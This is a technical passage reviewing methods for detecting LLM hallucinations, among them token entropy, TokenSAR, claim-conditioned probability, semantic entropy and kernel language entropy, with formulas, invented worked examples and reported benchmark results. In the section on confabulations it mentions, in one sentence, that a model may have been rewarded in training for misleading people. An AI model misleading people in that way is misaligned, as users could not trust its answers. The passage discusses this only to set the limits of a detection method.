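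Wording lowers AUROC because it adds more entropy to some questions than to others. If it added the same 0.95 nats to every question, their ranking wouldn't change, and neither would AUROC. But a date has many formats and a person may have several names, while a chemical symbol has one form, so a detector that ranks questions by string entropy is partly ranking them by how many ways the answer can be written.

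The decomposition also requires each string to have only one meaning. "Georgia" could mean the country or the American state in reply to "Where was she born?". In such cases $H(M\mid S)$ is above zero, and the two terms on the right sum to more than the string entropy.

### Which token carries the fact

Measuring $H(M)$ directly takes several sampled answers and a way to group them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. Scores that read the tokens of a single answer are cheaper, but wording affects them too. String entropy equals the expected sum of the token entropies along an answer, counting the token that ends it:

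$$H(S)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t H_t\Big]$$

In the Paris example, each of the four answers begins with a different token, so all 1.28 nats of entropy are at the first position. The choice of how to say "Paris" accounts for 0.95 nats.

Answering in a full sentence spreads the entropy over more token positions. The next table shows this for "The capital of France is Paris", with invented probabilities and one token per word.

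| Token | Probability | Alternatives | Entropy | What the choice affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | "Paris" 0.30, "It" 0.20 | 1.03 | Mostly how the reply opens |
| capital | 0.90 | "answer" 0.10 | 0.33 | Wording |
| of | 0.95 | "is" 0.05 | 0.20 | Wording and grammar |
| France | 0.99 | "the" 0.01 | 0.06 | Repetition of the question |
| is | 0.98 | "remains" 0.02 | 0.10 | Wording and grammar |
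| Paris | 0.97 | "Lyon" 0.03 | 0.13 | The fact |

Suppose the model instead writes the wrong answer, "The capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty", with the same probabilities at the first five positions. At the last position, "Almaty" has probability 0.55 and "Astana" 0.45, so the entropy there is 0.69 nats instead of 0.13. First-token entropy and maximum entropy are 1.03 for both sentences, so neither measure distinguishes them. Mean entropy rises only from 0.31 to 0.40, because the average includes five other tokens whose entropy is unchanged.

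A small change in phrasing can reverse that gap. "The capital city of the Republic of Kazakhstan is Almaty" has four more tokens. If each adds 0.02 nats to the total, the mean falls to 0.25, and the wrong answer about Kazakhstan looks more certain than the right answer about France.

Measuring entropy at a fixed token position doesn't solve this, because the answer's position depends on the phrasing. "Paris" comes first in "Paris is the capital of France" and last in "It's Paris".

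Names that take several tokens are also a problem, because the model's doubt may show in only one of them. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Ouagadougou", the capital of Burkina Faso, into "Ou", "agad" and "ougou", with probabilities of 0.40, 0.99 and 0.99. Hardly any other city fits after "Ou", so the last two probabilities mostly reflect spelling. A length-normalised score uses the geometric mean of all three probabilities, which is 0.73. If the name were a single token with the same doubt, it would score 0.40. The doubt can also come after the first token. A model that is unsure whether Costa Rica's capital is San José or San Salvador may give "San" a probability of 0.99, then divide the probability between "José" and "Salvador" at the next token.

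Numbers are also awkward to label token by token. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of factual answers in four languages, gives the example of a wrong price, "$1,699", which takes four tokens: "$", "1", "," and "699". A correct price could also contain the dollar sign and the comma, so any decision about whether to label them as errors would be arbitrary. The benchmark therefore labels short stretches of text, called claims, as right or wrong.

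One token may be enough if a method finds the right position. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measured entropy at the first content-bearing token of a greedily decoded answer, whereas plain first-token entropy would have measured the opening "The" in the sentence above. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the trivia sets PopQA and TriviaQA. The entropy score matched or slightly exceeded a measure of agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers, and combining the two added little. Gabriel and Wang note that the score has limits for confident falsehoods and long text.

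### Weighting tokens by relevance

TokenSAR, which weights tokens by their relevance to the meaning, doesn't have to find a single position. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, measure that relevance by deletion. They remove one token $y_t$ from the answer $y$, and a separate model $g$ scores how similar the shortened text is to the original, from 0 to 1, with the question $x$ included in both:

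$$R_t=1-\big|g(x\cup y,\;x\cup y\setminus\{y_t\})\big|$$

They then divide each relevance by the total and use the results to weight the negative log-probabilities:

$$\text{TokenSAR}(y)=\sum_t\frac{R_t}{\sum_n R_n}\big(-\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

In the paper's example, a model is asked about the ratio of an object's mass to its volume and answers "density of an object". The word "of" can contribute a large share of the uncertainty, even though deleting it barely changes the answer, while deleting "density" removes its meaning.

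Good weights greatly widen the gap between the scores of the two capital-city sentences. Suppose the city name has a weight of 0.75 and the other five tokens have 0.05 each. The plain average of the negative log-probabilities is 0.15 for the French sentence and 0.25 for the Kazakh one, while the weighted scores are 0.07 and 0.49.

To check how common the problem was, Duan and colleagues sampled ten answers from OPT-13B, an early open model, for each question in CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages. Most tokens had low relevance, and together they accounted for most of the uncertainty. This is partly because the uncertainty was summed over tokens and there were so many low-relevance ones.

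TokenSAR improved error detection modestly. Averaged over four chat models from 2023 and two question sets, TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ, its AUROC was 0.678, compared with 0.644 for the length-normalised score and 0.675 for the plain sum of negative log-probabilities. The length-normalised score is the closer comparison because TokenSAR's weights add up to one, which also removes the effect of length. Still, a gain of 0.003 over the plain sum is very small for a method that runs a similarity model once per token. The full SAR method, which also compares sampled answers with one another, reached 0.724, but comparing the answers without token weighting reached 0.727.

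One reason for the small gain may be that deletion measures how much a token matters to the sentence, not whether the model's alternatives to it would change the meaning. If a model splits its probability between "car" and "automobile", deleting either word would change the meaning a lot, so TokenSAR gives full weight to uncertainty that is only about wording. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) instead takes token weights from an encoder trained to compare facts. These weights raised the AUROC of mean token entropy from 0.640 to 0.678 on average, but lowered it from 0.738 to 0.699 on HotpotQA.

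### Claim-conditioned probability

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) examines the alternative tokens themselves. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) identifies three causes of a spread-out distribution: the choice of what kind of information to give next (a year of graduation or a field of study, for example), the choice among synonyms, and competition among facts. Only competition among facts suggests an error, so CCP tries to remove the effects of the other two.

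The method takes the ten most probable alternatives at each position and puts each in place of the word that the model wrote. A natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that judges whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither, then compares each altered text with the original. Alternatives that entail the original count as the same meaning. Those that contradict it count as rival facts, and neutral ones drop out as a different kind of information:

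$$\text{CCP}(x_j)=\frac{\sum_{k\,:\,\text{entail}}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k\,:\,\text{entail or contradict}}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}$$

Here $x_j$ is the word at position $j$ and $x_j^k$ are the alternatives, including the word itself. Function words such as "the" and "of" automatically get a CCP of 1. The uncertainty of a whole claim $C$ is one minus the product over its words:

$$\text{CCP}_{\text{claim}}(C)=1-\prod_{j\in C}\text{CCP}(x_j)$$

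Suppose that after "The film came out in", a model gives "autumn" a probability of 0.40, "fall" 0.20, "spring" 0.15, "1962" 0.15 and "France" 0.10, and writes "autumn". Token confidence is only 0.40 and entropy is 1.49 nats, partly because "autumn" and "fall" split the probability of the same answer. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) counts only the words that agree with "autumn" or contradict it, so it leaves out the year and the country. It divides the 0.60 for "autumn" and "fall" by the 0.75 for those two and "spring", which gives 0.80.

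In the sentences about capitals, CCP ignores "The" because it is a function word. If the NLI model also labels every alternative before the city name as neutral, the claim's uncertainty is 0.03 for Paris and 0.45 for Almaty, a separation that the mean and maximum entropies did not show.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies, which are much longer than short answers, and used an automatic fact-checker for most of the labels. CCP had the highest AUROC on all four models in English, from 0.58 on GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.71 on Jais 13B. The best competing score reached 0.54 and 0.64 on those two models. OpenAI's interface returned only five alternatives per token, which may have lowered CCP's AUROC on GPT-3.5-turbo. Part of CCP's advantage comes from using a simple word list to ignore function words, which accounted for 0.03 of its AUROC.

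The MUCH benchmark is closer to short factual answers, with an average length of 24.5 tokens. Two GPT models labelled its claims, and it includes only the answers on which they fully agreed. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) later compared the same methods on 9,359 claims from human-labelled answers by 16 models. The table gives AUROC for these two tests and for the 100 biography claims from Vicuna 13B that people checked.

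| Test | Token entropy | SAR, adapted to claims | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, human labels | 0.69 | not tested | 0.78 |
| MUCH, machine labels | 0.737 | 0.746 | 0.772 |
| Short answers, human labels, 2026 | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.691 |

CCP's lead over token entropy shrinks from 0.09 to 0.035 and then to 0.018. The 2026 figures are each method's best result over several settings. The lead is probably smaller partly because MUCH leaves function words out of every method's score, so token entropy already includes that part of CCP's correction. Short answers may also leave less uncertainty about what kind of information comes next.

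Estimates of how much time CCP adds vary widely. Fadeeva and colleagues found that it added 8% to the running time with a 350-million-parameter NLI model, and 3% with a 22-million-parameter model that worked just as well. On MUCH, CCP added 124% to the generation time, compared with 0.3% for token entropy. In the 2026 test, a 70-million-parameter NLI model reduced CCP's AUROC to about 0.57, so using a small NLI model to save time is risky, at least on short answers.

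CCP also has a weakness with very short replies, because it considers only the next word. In the first Paris example, "It's" and "The" are neutral alternatives to "Paris", so CCP drops them and returns 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. The model's total probability for Paris is 0.90, because the replies that begin with "It's" and "The" also end in Paris. CCP can't count those replies without generating them.

Kernel Token Contradiction (KTC), the 2026 paper's method, replaces the NLI model with word statistics from Wikipedia. Tokens that often have the same neighbours, such as "699" and "499", can fill the same slot, so KTC treats them as contradictory. "An" and "the" have different neighbours, so KTC treats them as compatible. KTC then computes an entropy that equals ordinary token entropy when all the candidates fully contradict one another and falls towards zero when none do.

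It reached an AUROC of 0.680 while adding under 6% to the generation time, without a graphics processor. It also did better than CCP on the claims it flagged most strongly, but not on a larger set with machine labels. The word statistics are crude. On a scale where 1 means fully compatible, pairs of synonyms averaged 0.86 and pairs of different animals 0.83, so a model's uncertainty between two animals would look almost the same as a choice between synonyms.

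### Asking for a phrase

Changing the prompt is often simpler than correcting the score. Kossen and colleagues compared prompts that ask for an answer "as briefly as possible" with prompts that ask for one short but complete sentence. The sentence prompts produced about six times as many tokens. If the brief prompt turns all three Paris replies into "Paris", the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1. String entropy is then 0.33 nats, all of it from doubt about the fact. The first token now also reflects the model's choice of city, and no other words dilute that signal.

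This works well when the answer has one usual short form and the model follows the instruction. Capital cities, chemical symbols and years mostly have such a form, and more kinds of answer do if the prompt fixes a format, such as a four-digit year or a surname only. If rival answers share a first token, as with San José and San Salvador, the score has to cover the whole phrase.

Even short answers can have high entropy when the same answer can be worded in several ways. A model that puts all its probability on one country may still split it between "United States" (0.5), "USA" (0.3) and "America" (0.2). The entropy is then 1.03 nats, all of it from wording. This equals the entropy over meanings in the Kazakhstan example, where the probability was split between different cities.

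## Semantic entropy: measuring uncertainty over meanings

Semantic entropy estimates the part of string entropy that comes from meaning. To compute it, researchers sample several answers, group those that share a meaning and take the entropy over the groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper from the same Oxford group, changed the formula and tested it on more models and datasets.

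### Sampling and grouping answers

Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to the same question from a model at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. They draw each token from the model's 50 most probable tokens, and only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 0.9, which excludes very unlikely continuations. They also sample an eleventh answer at temperature 0.1 and treat it as the model's best answer. They mark this answer right or wrong and use the other ten to estimate the model's uncertainty.

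An algorithm then sorts the ten answers into semantic clusters. It puts two answers together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" entail each other. "It opened in May 1932" entails "It opened in 1932", but not the reverse, so they go into different clusters.

The entailment test includes the question because "Paris" isn't a claim on its own. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." Kuhn and colleagues ran the test with DeBERTa-large, a fairly small NLI model. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers, and asked it whether the first entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither.

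Ten answers make 45 pairs, but the algorithm doesn't have to test them all. It compares each new answer with the first member of each existing cluster, adds the answer to the first cluster that matches, and starts a new cluster if none does. If the first cluster to form ends up with six answers, the second with three and the third with one, the algorithm makes 12 comparisons, each in both directions. This shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C.

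### From clusters to a score

Each cluster now needs a probability. Let $\tilde p(s\mid x)$ be the length-normalised probability of an answer $s$, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The probability of cluster $C_i$ is its share of the total:

$$P(C_i\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{s\in C_i}\tilde p(s\mid x)}{\sum_j\sum_{s\in C_j}\tilde p(s\mid x)}$$

Semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of these shares:

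$$\text{SE}(x)=-\sum_i P(C_i\mid x)\ln P(C_i\mid x)$$

Length normalisation keeps long sentences from getting almost no weight, but the normalised values can add up to more than 1. Dividing each value by their total makes them add up to 1.

Discrete semantic entropy needs no token probabilities. It uses the same entropy formula but estimates each cluster's probability by counting. If $n_i$ of the $M$ sampled answers are in cluster $C_i$, then

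$$P(C_i\mid x)\approx\frac{n_i}{M}$$

Farquhar and colleagues used this version for GPT-4, whose output probabilities were not available to them at the time.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" ten times, and the answers form clusters of six, three and one. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Meaning | Answers | Share by count | Sum of length-normalised probabilities | Share by probability |
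|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astana | 6 | 0.600 | 4.2 | 0.646 |
| Almaty | 3 | 0.300 | 1.8 | 0.277 |
| Tashkent | 1 | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.077 |

The discrete score is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90\text{ nats}$$

The probability-weighted score is slightly lower, at 0.84 nats, because the Astana answers also have higher probabilities on average. In this version, likely answers both appear more often in the sample and get more weight each time they appear. Length normalisation limits this effect by bringing the probabilities of most answers closer together, which may be one reason why the two versions perform so similarly.

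If the six Astana answers had used four different wordings, two of them twice, and the three Almaty answers had used two, the entropy over wordings instead of meanings would have been 1.89 nats.

Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, whichever answer the model returns. A user would see the same 0.90 nats with the correct answer, Astana, as with the wrong one, Almaty.

Kuhn and colleagues' original formula was an average over clusters, $-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_i\ln p(C_i\mid x)$, where $|C|$ is the number of clusters. They described it as an unbiased estimate of semantic entropy. An average over sampled answers would be unbiased, because common meanings appear in the sample more often than rare ones. Averaging over clusters gives the single Tashkent answer as much weight as all six Astana answers together. With cluster probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the formula gives 1.34 nats,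 while the actual entropy is 0.90.

The researchers, from Oxford's OATML group, later explained the change in a blog post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They found that weighting by probability gave much better results. They had also fixed tokenizer bugs that had made the scores in the 2023 paper much worse, so those scores are a poor guide to how well the method works.

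### How much ten answers can show

With ten samples, the discrete score can't exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, which it reaches when all ten answers differ in meaning. A model that chooses evenly among a thousand dates has a true semantic entropy of 6.91 nats but scores at most 2.30. Ten answers can also form only 42 combinations of cluster sizes, so many questions receive the same score.

The cap probably does little harm to error detection, because a model that gives ten different answers to a factual question is unlikely to be right whether its true entropy is 3 nats or 7. Missed alternatives matter more when entropy is low. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time, there is an 11% chance that all ten samples agree and the score is zero. A rival answer with a probability of 0.05 is absent from 60% of ten-sample sets.

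These omissions bias the score downwards. Discrete semantic entropy is a plug-in estimator, as *SENECA* (2026) notes, because it puts observed frequencies straight into the entropy formula. For $K$ meanings and $M$ answers, the average shortfall is about $(K-1)/(2M)$ nats by a standard approximation, or 0.1 nats for three meanings and ten answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found the expected underestimate in language models too.

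The number of clusters is itself a useful signal. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from OPT-30B. On TriviaQA, the answers formed 1.89 clusters on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The number of clusters alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was larger on CoQA, where the model could read a passage containing the answer, with 0.66 for the number of clusters and 0.77 for semantic entropy. Ten answers split nine to one or five to five both count as two clusters, but their entropies are 0.33 and 0.69 nats.

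OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes about ten times as much computation as generating a single answer, including comparing the answers, and considers about five samples plenty. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) matched the AUROC of the *Nature* method with 59% of its samples, using a Bayesian estimate and sampling more answers for harder questions.

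### The question-answering and mathematics experiments

Farquhar and colleagues ran their main experiment on five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google) and SVAMP (elementary-school math word problems). From each dataset, they drew 400 questions for testing and another 400 to train the methods that need it.

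The experiments covered 30 combinations of five datasets and six chat or instruction-tuned models from 2023: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", and answers averaged 96 characters. This left little room for intermediate steps, so the SVAMP results provide almost no evidence about long chains of reasoning. GPT-4 judged whether each low-temperature answer meant the same as the reference answer.

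The researchers also left out the source passages, because the models made too few errors with them. Kossen and colleagues later added the TriviaQA passages to the prompts of Llama 2 7B, and its average semantic entropy on short answers fell from 1.84 nats, not far below the cap, to 0.50. The score therefore rises when the model lacks information, as its designers intended.

Semantic entropy competed with three other methods:

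- String entropy, computed from length-normalised probabilities of the sampled answers without grouping them.
- A version of P(True) in which the model sees the sampled answers as "brainstormed" ideas, along with up to 20 solved examples, before judging its best answer.
- Embedding regression, a classifier trained on labelled questions to predict from the model's final internal state whether its answer is right.

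Averaged over the 30 combinations, AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for string entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for embedding regression. The discrete version performed about as well as the probability-weighted one. Semantic entropy also improved accuracy the most when the system refused to answer its most uncertain questions.

Semantic entropy's average score was between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size, so a tenfold increase in parameters made little difference. P(True) seemed to improve with size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it might become more competitive in very capable models. Embedding regression did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids that problem because it uses no labelled examples.

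The advantage over string entropy may vary a good deal between datasets. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) includes these AUROC figures for the same five:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Discrete version | String entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.758 | 0.670 |
| SQuAD | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.719 | 0.598 |
| NQ | 0.724 | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.647 |
| SVAMP | 0.841 | 0.845 | 0.835 | 0.573 |
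| BioASQ | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.678 | 0.790 |

Semantic entropy scores 0.164 higher than string entropy on BioASQ but at most 0.031 higher on any other dataset. The stated margins of error are about 0.02 to 0.03, so most of the smaller differences could be noise. The two scores are nearly equal on the word problems, perhaps because answers that are worded differently usually also give different numbers.

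Kossen and colleagues point out that BioASQ is unusual because it contains many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these questions have few distinct meanings, which keeps semantic entropy low, and a model can guess many of them correctly. Part of the lead on BioASQ may therefore come from separating yes-or-no questions from open ones, which would happen even if the model knew nothing about biology.

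In later tests, semantic entropy also outperformed the probability of a single answer, which takes less compute to obtain. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compares semantic entropy with the negative log-likelihood of one answer. Averaged across models, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.826 against 0.646 on TriviaQA, 0.760 against 0.662 on BioASQ and 0.702 against 0.622 on MedicalQA, a set of medical questions. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of grouping by meaning, because semantic entropy also used several samples and the log-likelihood used only one.

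### Short-phrase answers

Farquhar and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment in which the models had to answer as concisely as possible. Short answers leave less variation in wording for semantic entropy to correct. If the ten replies about Kazakhstan are just "Astana" six times, "Almaty" three times and "Tashkent" once, the entropy is 0.90 nats whether it is computed over strings or over meanings.

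In the earlier paper, Kuhn and colleagues still found a significantly higher AUROC for semantic entropy than for string entropy on OPT-30B, even though the TriviaQA answers were mostly single words or very short phrases. But Gabriel and Wang later found that, with newer models, the entropy of one well-chosen token worked as well as agreement among ten samples, which suggests that the extra sampling often adds little when answers are short.

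AUROC figures for short phrases and full sentences are also hard to compare, because the marking differs. For short phrases, Farquhar and colleagues counted an answer as right if its word-overlap F1 score against the reference exceeded 0.5. For sentences, they had GPT-4 judge the meaning. Kossen and colleagues followed the same two procedures with Llama 2 70B, whose accuracy on TriviaQA was 75.7% for short phrases and 85.0% for sentences. Its accuracy on their other three datasets was also 9 to 13 percentage points lower for short phrases. The model had the same weights in both settings, so the prompt and the marking changed which answers counted as errors. Any difference in AUROC between the two lengths is partly due to this change.

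### Examples from the *Nature* paper

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference between string entropy and semantic entropy with four questions answered by LLaMA 2 Chat 70B. One asks which sector of construction includes refineries, power generation and manufacturing plants. The sampled answers include "All the above are under the industrial sector of construction", a longer sentence that repeats the list from the question, and another that says "heavy industrial sector". String entropy is high because the wording differs, so it wrongly predicts a confabulation. Semantic entropy is computed after clustering these answers together, and it correctly predicts that the model isn't confabulating.

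String entropy and semantic entropy agree on two of the other questions. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, the model says in different samples that it regulates the cell's skeleton, genetic recombination or lipid metabolism. The reference answer is that it transports lipids. Both the wording and the meaning change from sample to sample, so both scores are high. When asked which European country has fado as its national music, the model keeps replying with almost the same sentence about Portugal, so both scores are low.

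Semantic entropy does worse on a question about when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples give 1998 and others give 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the two-way test separates them. If two of three samples gave the full date and one gave only the year, the discrete score would be 0.64 nats, the same as if two gave one city and the third gave another. Semantic entropy therefore wrongly predicts a confabulation, while string entropy correctly stays low because the sentences are similar.

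A looser test that required entailment in only one direction would group the two dates together, but it could also merge answers that differ, since a vague answer can follow from several incompatible precise ones. For example, "1 October 1998" and "12 March 1998" both entail "1998". How much precision matters depends on the question, and the entailment rule has no parameter for this.

The clustering can also merge answers that it should keep apart. In one example from OATML, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. The researchers recommend checking real examples before using the method in a product.

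### Confabulations and repeated errors

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to confabulations. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, the G12C form of the protein KRAS, and sometimes gives G12D, although the prompt is identical.

Farquhar and colleagues exclude several kinds of error that can look the same to a user. A model may have learned a common misconception from its training data, or training may have rewarded it for misleading people. It may also make the same reasoning mistake every time. Farquhar acknowledged in a 2024 University of Oxford press release that the method won't catch consistent mistakes.

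In the main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues marked answers only as right or wrong and didn't separate confabulations from other errors. The AUROC of 0.790 therefore also counts stable errors, which the method isn't designed to find, so they regard it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. Correct answers can also lower the figure if the model is uncertain about them. In the Kazakhstan example, a detector may flag the model's best answer, "Astana", even though it is correct.

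Farquhar and colleagues also infer that confabulations are a principal category of error, because semantic entropy detects errors better than embedding regression, even though the regression can learn to spot other kinds of mistake too. This is weak evidence, since the regression may have been a poor detector. It learned from 400 labelled questions, while the internal state of a LLaMA 2 model has thousands of dimensions.

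Results on a newer model suggest that stable errors can be common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-8B on only the questions whose sampled answers all fell into one cluster. Semantic entropy is zero for every such question, so its AUROC is 0.5. When a score is constant, the area under its precision-recall curve equals the share of right answers, so the paper's figures for semantic entropy imply that 75.1% of the unanimous answers were right on TriviaQA and 55.8% on CSQA. About a quarter of the unanimous TriviaQA answers were therefore wrong, and a detector based on semantic entropy would have passed them all.

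Semantic entropy is weakest as a signal of error where models have learned popular mistakes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Mean semantic entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the sampled answers hardly varied in meaning in either case. The experiment used five samples at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves less room for disagreement than ten samples at temperature 1, so the settings may partly explain the low AUROC.

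## Where semantic entropy fails, and methods that revise it

Each step in computing semantic entropy can go wrong. The classifier may misjudge whether two answers mean the same thing. Clustering treats any two answers as either identical in meaning or completely different. Ten samples cover only part of what a model could write, and sometimes all ten contain the same mistake. Most later methods fix only one of these faults.

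Hoche and colleagues split every method of this kind into an operator and an aggregator. The operator compares two answers at a time, which produces a matrix $S$ of scores for all pairs of samples. The aggregator $F$ turns this matrix into one uncertainty score, $U=F(S)$. In semantic entropy, the operator is the two-way entailment test and the aggregator is the entropy over clusters. Most new methods have changed the aggregator but kept an operator built for a different task. Hoche and colleagues argue that the operator is the bigger problem.

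### Misjudging whether two answers match

To test the usual operators, Hoche and colleagues built sets of 1,000 answer pairs, each set aimed at one kind of mistake.

| Operator | Pairs of answers | Similarity should be | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | Two right answers of very different lengths | High | 0.29 |
| NLI model | A right sentence and the reference answer on its own | High | 0.27 |
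| General sentence encoder | A right answer and a copy with the key fact changed | Low | 0.91 |
| The language model's hidden states | Contradictory answers with the same ending | Low | 0.87 |

NLI models are trained on complete sentences written by people, and they test for entailment, not for whether two answers state the same fact. "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris" differ enough in form to get a low score. A general sentence encoder, which turns a text into a vector, mostly measures topic, so it gives similar vectors to two sentences about the capital of France even if one names Madrid. Hidden states give too much weight to the most recent words.

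Separating answers that share a meaning raises semantic entropy. Suppose ten answers all name the right city, five briefly and five in long sentences. An operator that separates them by length gives 0.69 nats instead of zero. Merging answers with different meanings lowers semantic entropy. If five answers name Paris and five name Madrid, an operator that merges them gives zero instead of 0.69 nats.

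Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to compare answers to the same question. They sampled several answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each question in NQ-Open, and a larger model marked every answer right or wrong. They then formed triplets of two right answers, $a$ and $p$, and one wrong answer, $n$. The encoder reads the question with one answer and outputs a vector, and the similarity $s$ of two answers is the inner product of their vectors. Training minimises

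$$\max\big(0,\;s(a,n)-s(a,p)+0.2\big)$$

which reaches zero once the two right answers are more similar than the right and wrong ones by at least 0.2. The wrong answer has the same topic and often the same sentence structure, so the encoder can separate it only by the fact it states. When Hoche and colleagues took the wrong answers from other questions instead, AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.705 for a score computed from the encoder's similarities.

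The main test covered 18 combinations of models and datasets, half of them with questions about images, and used 20 samples per question. The new encoder improved 120 of 126 results. It raised the mean AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726, and the best method that used it reached 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best method without it. It is also faster because it processes each answer once instead of every pair of answers. Comparing the answers to one question took 0.03–0.04 seconds, while the NLI model took more than a second.

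Some of this gain reflects a weak baseline, which left unusual room for improvement. Ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.577 on TriviaQA here, close to chance, compared with 0.787 in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, though the two papers used different models. The main comparison also used an NLI classifier, whereas Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare sentence-length answers.

The training method assumes that all right answers to a question are equivalent. This should help with questions like the BSkyB launch date, where the entailment test separated two right answers. The assumption fits questions like "Name a river in France" less well, because the right answers differ in meaning.

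Pairs of wrong answers never appear in training, so the encoder might not group them properly. To test this, Hoche and colleagues measured the similarity between two paraphrases that name Paris as the capital of France, and between two that name Madrid. The similarities were 0.975 and 0.980, so the encoder grouped the wrong pair about as tightly as the right one. This single example doesn't show whether the encoder separates two different wrong answers, such as Madrid and Lyon. If it merged them, semantic entropy would be too low on questions where the model is guessing.

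The same encoder supplies the token weights that improved mean token entropy on average but made it worse on HotpotQA. The encoder averages token vectors to get the vector for an answer, so longer token vectors have more influence on its direction. Hoche and colleagues use the vector lengths as weights. In 232 correct answers from Mistral 7B, the token with the largest weight was part of the reference answer 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a token chosen at random.

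### Answers that are similar but not the same

Even a perfect yes-or-no comparison loses information. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, point out that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" just as completely as it separates "apple" from "house". Their method keeps the degrees of similarity. It puts the pairwise similarities into a matrix called a kernel, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and computes the von Neumann entropy:

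$$\text{VNE}(K)=-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i$$

Here $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix. They are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they act as probabilities in the formula. The total is concentrated in one eigenvalue when the answers are very similar and spread evenly across the eigenvalues when the answers are unrelated.

Suppose three samples give the launch date as "1998", "1 October 1998" and "2001". If the first two have a similarity of 0.8 and neither resembles the third, the kernel is

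$$K=\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8&0\\0.8&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The table shows how the score depends on that one similarity.

| Similarity of "1998" and "1 October 1998" | Eigenvalues | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.60, 0.33, 0.07 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.64 |

The first row is the discrete semantic entropy with three clusters, and the last row is the discrete semantic entropy with two. Kernel language entropy can take any value between these two, and it includes semantic entropy as a special case.

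Nikitin and colleagues compute the similarities from a graph. Each answer is a node, and the NLI model's probabilities determine the weight of the edge between two answers. If $W$ is the matrix of edge weights and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of each node's total edge weight, then $L=D-W$ is the graph Laplacian. One of their two kernels, the heat kernel, is $e^{-tL}$. It describes how heat placed on one node would spread along the edges, and $t$ controls how far it spreads.

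The parameter $t$ affects the score. For two answers joined by an edge of weight $w$ and connected to nothing else, the scaled similarity is $\tanh(wt)$. With $w=0.8$, the similarity is 0.38 when $t=0.5$ and 0.92 when $t=2$, so the three dates would score 1.05 nats and 0.75 nats respectively. Nikitin and colleagues choose $t$ on validation questions, or by adding edges to an empty graph and avoiding values at which the entropy collapses too early.

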